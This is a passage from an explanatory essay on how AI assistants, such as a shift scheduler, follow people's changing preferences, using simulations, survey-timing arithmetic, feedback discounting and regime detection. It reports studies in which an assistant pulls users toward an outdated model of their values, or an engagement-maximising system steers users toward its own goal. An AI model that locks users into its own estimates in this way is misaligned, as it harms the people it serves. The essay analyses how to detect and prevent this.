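A recession is more like a jump than a steady drift. In one set of simulations, Tomašev and colleagues modelled a jump by moving the environment 0.8 units, then counted the steps until average utility returned to 90 percent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the assistant's pull was stronger. It was much slower when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, because the assistant was then pulling hard towards a model it rarely updated.

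They also compared pulls of 0.1 and 0.5 after a larger shock of 1.5 units, in a simulation of 150 steps. People with the weaker pull recovered quickly. Those with the stronger pull stayed far from the new environment and kept using their assistants, which still agreed with them. The paper describes these people as trapped, but it also proves that any displacement eventually dies away if all the rates are positive, so "trapped" here means very slow to recover. We can use the two equations to work out how slow, keeping λ and w at their defaults:

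| Pull (α) | Person's lag under steady drift | Assistant's lag | Gap between them | Steps for the person to get halfway after a shock | Share of the shock left after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 14 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 130 | 10 | 80 | 37% |

Learning faster reduces the person's lag, which depends on the ratio of α to λ. If a scheduler's pull is five times as strong, it has to learn five times as fast to keep the worker's lag at 40 steps.

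The paper also tests weakening the pull whenever the person is far from E. That alone left M near its old position, and M dragged the person back once the pull strengthened again. Speeding up the assistant's learning at the same time largely prevented this. But a real system can't measure a person's distance from the best possible values, so it would need a substitute, such as a rise in local unemployment.

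### What these results assume

The lags and recovery times follow from the equations and don't describe any observed group of people. Tomašev and colleagues chose the values of α, λ and w, and a time step could represent a day or a year. They also built in the pull towards past values, so the simulations can't test whether it exists. The persuasion experiments described earlier showed that AI can move people towards a position chosen by researchers, which is only indirect evidence that an assistant draws people back to their own earlier values.

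The model also assumes that E defines the best values to hold, so any delay in following it counts as a loss. The paper acknowledges that attachment to older values can protect people when a society changes for the worse, for example by eroding human rights. If a recession leads workers to accept less for giving up their evenings, perhaps the firm should want its model to lag.

The arithmetic about the gap is useful even without these assumptions. If the worker and the scheduler can influence each other, their agreement is weak evidence that either is up to date.

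### How often to ask again

Each survey costs money, but the longer the firm waits between surveys, the longer it uses outdated answers. Suppose a survey costs C per worker, a worker's goal changes *r* times a month on average, and an outdated schedule costs the worker L a month. If changes are rare, the best interval between surveys is about √(2C/(*r*L)) months. Stigler and Becker's rule for how often a shopper should compare prices has the same form.

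Asking a worker about their goals takes half an hour of paid time, which costs 15 dollars. The scheduler that withheld thirty shifts in a year cost the worker 100 dollars a month. At these costs, the firm should ask roughly every four months if goals change once every five years, or roughly every seven weeks if nearby layoffs make a change likely within ten months.

The firm also needs to know how often people's preferences change, which depends heavily on what counts as a change. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six of their preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated the same preferences again. The researchers counted an experience as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by a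 minimum number of points on a seven-point scale.

| Minimum movement | Share of events that changed preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Li and colleagues use the three-point threshold. Many of the smaller movements could be ordinary inconsistency, like that in the kidney study. The researchers left out cancelled events, which could have shown how much ratings move when the planned event never happens. Most participants were also under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training. Still, by the three-point standard, more than four in five events left preferences unchanged, so the firm should treat news such as a partner's job loss as a reason to ask the worker again, without assuming it knows the answer.

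Some AI agents ask what a person wants only when they are unsure. This saves effort, but an agent with an outdated belief may be confident in it and not ask. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, prove that if such an agent never learns from corrections after it acts, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If each correction reveals the right action and the agent updates immediately, it needs to make only about one mistake each time the person's preferences change.

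The test used simulated users whose preferences changed partway through. The table shows how often the agents succeeded after having a chance to adapt.

| Agent | Household and office tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of the user | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting when unsure | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Accepts corrections after acting | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

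In the household and office tasks, the agent that asked only when unsure did worse than an agent with no memory. The first agent was confident in its stored notes about the old preferences, so it had stopped asking.

Liang and colleagues paired their agents with users who reliably corrected mistakes. An overtime worker often can't correct the scheduler, because the worker has no chance to respond to a shift it never offered. So the scheduler should keep offering a few shifts at random, even to workers who usually refuse. In a boom, the worker loses only the time it takes to decline each offer.

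A worker may also have to give something up to correct the scheduler. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies this problem in theory, for users of a system that maximises the time they spend on it. Suppose a tempting kind of video holds a user for ten minutes and a kind they value more holds them for five. The user has to refuse the tempting kind more than half the time before the system gains by showing the other kind. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now, so only users who look far enough ahead will do it, and the rest end up serving the system's goal. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, considerably reduces how far ahead users need to look.

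A worker who wants some overtime but fewer late shifts has a similar problem if refusing late shifts makes the scheduler offer less overtime of every kind. A "not this kind of shift" button would let the worker correct the model without losing other offers.

### How much weight to give recent answers

Once the firm has new answers, it has to decide how quickly they should replace the old ones. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on this problem for language models, adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of responses that people have compared. It multiplies the weight of each comparison by a discount factor γ for every step of its age. With γ at 0.95, a comparison from 20 steps earlier has about a third of the weight of a new one.

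The researchers simulated a change in preferences by labelling older data with one reward model and newer data with another. The method that discounts older data was up to 20% more accurate than the ordinary method when the change came late and affected most comparisons. When they simulated a gradual shift from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, its accuracy was above 60%, against about 55% for the ordinary method. Adding the date to each prompt hardly helped. Discounting did no harm when preferences didn't change.

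These results show that discounting can follow a change that researchers put into the data, which is easier than following changes in real people. Son and colleagues also assume in their proofs that a limit on total drift is known, and they use it to choose γ, but a firm would have to guess that limit.

The choice of γ matters because old answers help average out noise. Suppose each month the worker names the lowest hourly pay they would accept, with a typical error of 10 dollars. The scheduler takes a weighted average of these answers. A recession then lowers the true value from 40 dollars to 20.

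| Discount per month (γ) | Typical error in a long boom | Remaining bias six months into the recession | Months until the estimate falls below $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $1.60 | $14.70 | 14 |
| 0.8 | $3.33 | $5.24 | 4 |
| 0.5 | $5.77 | $0.31 | 2 |

The last column ignores noise. Noise matters because the scheduler starts to predict acceptances once its estimate falls below the overtime rate of 30 dollars an hour. With γ at 0.5, random errors alone would push the estimate below 30 dollars in about 4 percent of boom months. With γ at 0.8, this would almost never happen, and the scheduler would still detect the recession within four months.

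This γ is equivalent to 1 − λ in the DeepMind model. In that model, the assistant observes the person's values without error, so faster learning doesn't have this drawback. The table shows why a firm with noisy answers shouldn't make λ as large as possible. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that rapid adjustment could cause undesirable oscillations.

More recent work applies similar ideas over different timescales. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) uses decaying weights within one long conversation, because what a user wants can change from one message to the next. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) makes the value of each recommendation depend on the time period. It measures success by dynamic regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best item for the current period. Dynamic regret also suits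 the scheduler, since a single best policy for both booms and recessions would be a poor target.

Making preferences depend on the period also avoids a weakness of discounting by age. If recessions come ten years apart, the most useful data about the next one may be ten years old, and even a γ of 0.95 per month gives them only 0.2 percent of the weight of a new answer. The firm should keep its recession records and give them more weight when a new recession begins.

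A model can also learn a person's conflicting preferences in advance. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models on pairs of opposite answers to the same dilemma, such as a cautious answer and a bold one. In a multiple-choice test, a small model trained on only one side of each pair was 85% accurate when asked for that side but 35% accurate when asked for the other. Training it on both sides with their method raised these figures to 88% and 82%. With a larger model, standard training on both sides did nearly as well as their method, so much of the benefit comes from including both kinds of answer. The study did not test change over time, but it suggests a scheduler could learn a worker's boom and recession goals together and use recent replies to choose between them.

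### Recognise a change of regime

If the worker's goal switches suddenly, the scheduler needs to recognise which regime the worker is in. Suppose the worker accepts 10 percent of offers in the boom regime and 90 percent in the recession regime. Each acceptance multiplies the odds of the recession regime by nine, and each refusal divides them by nine. If the probability of the recession regime starts at 1 percent, three acceptances in a row raise it to 88 percent. If news of layoffs has already raised the starting probability to 20 percent, two acceptances raise it to 95 percent.

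Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the worker's acceptance rate rises only from 20 to 40 percent, the scheduler needs about 60 offers to reach the same 88 percent. It can reach that level sooner by making one offer to each of 60 workers and pooling their replies, but this shows only that workers in general have changed, not that any particular worker has.

The right threshold depends on what the scheduler does next. An unwanted offer wastes a moment of the worker's time, while an unwanted compulsory shift leaves the worker 40 dollars worse off. The scheduler can therefore offer shifts on weak evidence, but should have strong evidence before it assigns one without asking.

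A scheduler built on a language model could also try to infer changes in workers' preferences from what they tell it, though Li and colleagues found that language models do this poorly. They simulated users with six months of conversations. In these, a life event changed a user's preference, and the user mentioned the event but not the new preference. The best of 25 models answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, where guessing would score 20%. The low scores partly reflect how the researchers selected the questions, since they kept only those that five models got wrong without the history. All 25 models did worse when a preference had changed, and their wrong answers matched the old preference more often than chance would predict.

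In a further test, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answered only 27% and 58% of questions correctly, even when they were shown just the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the scores to 49% and 69%. Similarly, if a worker mentions that their partner has lost some hours, the scheduler may be unable to tell whether the worker now wants overtime, or may treat a guess as fact. The scheduler should ask directly and store the answer in plain words.

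### When the worker agrees with the outdated model

All these methods treat the worker's latest answers as the best evidence of what they want now. This is a problem in the kind of lock-in described at the start, where the worker has adjusted to getting no overtime and no longer wants it. Retraining on the worker's answers makes the model more accurate but continues the lock-in.

The DeepMind equations show how this can become permanent. Suppose a recession has lowered the worker's valuation of a free hour (V) to 20 dollars while the scheduler's estimate (M) is still 40. If the worker then stops learning from conditions directly, *w* is zero, and V and M can only move towards each other. With α and λ both at 0.1, they meet at 30 dollars and stay there. After that, the firm won't find an error however often it retrains the model. If λ had been 0.9 from the start, they would have met at 22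 dollars, so fast updating can prevent much of the lock-in but can't reverse it.

Discounting old data makes the problem worse because the answers from before the scheduler arrived lose weight first. With a monthly γ of 0.8, a year-old answer has 7 percent of the weight of a new one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a general form of this problem, in which repeatedly updating a reward model keeps it closer to what the system currently does but also creates a feedback loop between the system and the model that evaluates it.

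Satisfaction surveys may not reveal the problem either. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, argues that a chatbot's responses can come to depend more on past conversations and less on what the user is saying now, while the user finds the chatbot more helpful and familiar. The argument is conceptual, with no data, but it fits the worker's case because someone who has stopped wanting overtime has no reason to complain about not getting it.

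To detect this kind of lock-in, the firm needs evidence unaffected by the scheduler, which the baseline group suggested earlier can provide. If workers in that group want overtime in the recession and the others don't, the scheduler has probably caused the difference. The firm could then restore ordinary offers for a few months and ask everyone again. It should also permanently keep old answers and a record of which shifts it offered to whom.

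Some workers may still say they prefer their evenings free. They might be locked in, or they might have found that they like the life they have now. More data on what they currently want can't settle which goals the scheduler should serve, so the firm has to return to the choice between their earlier and present ones.
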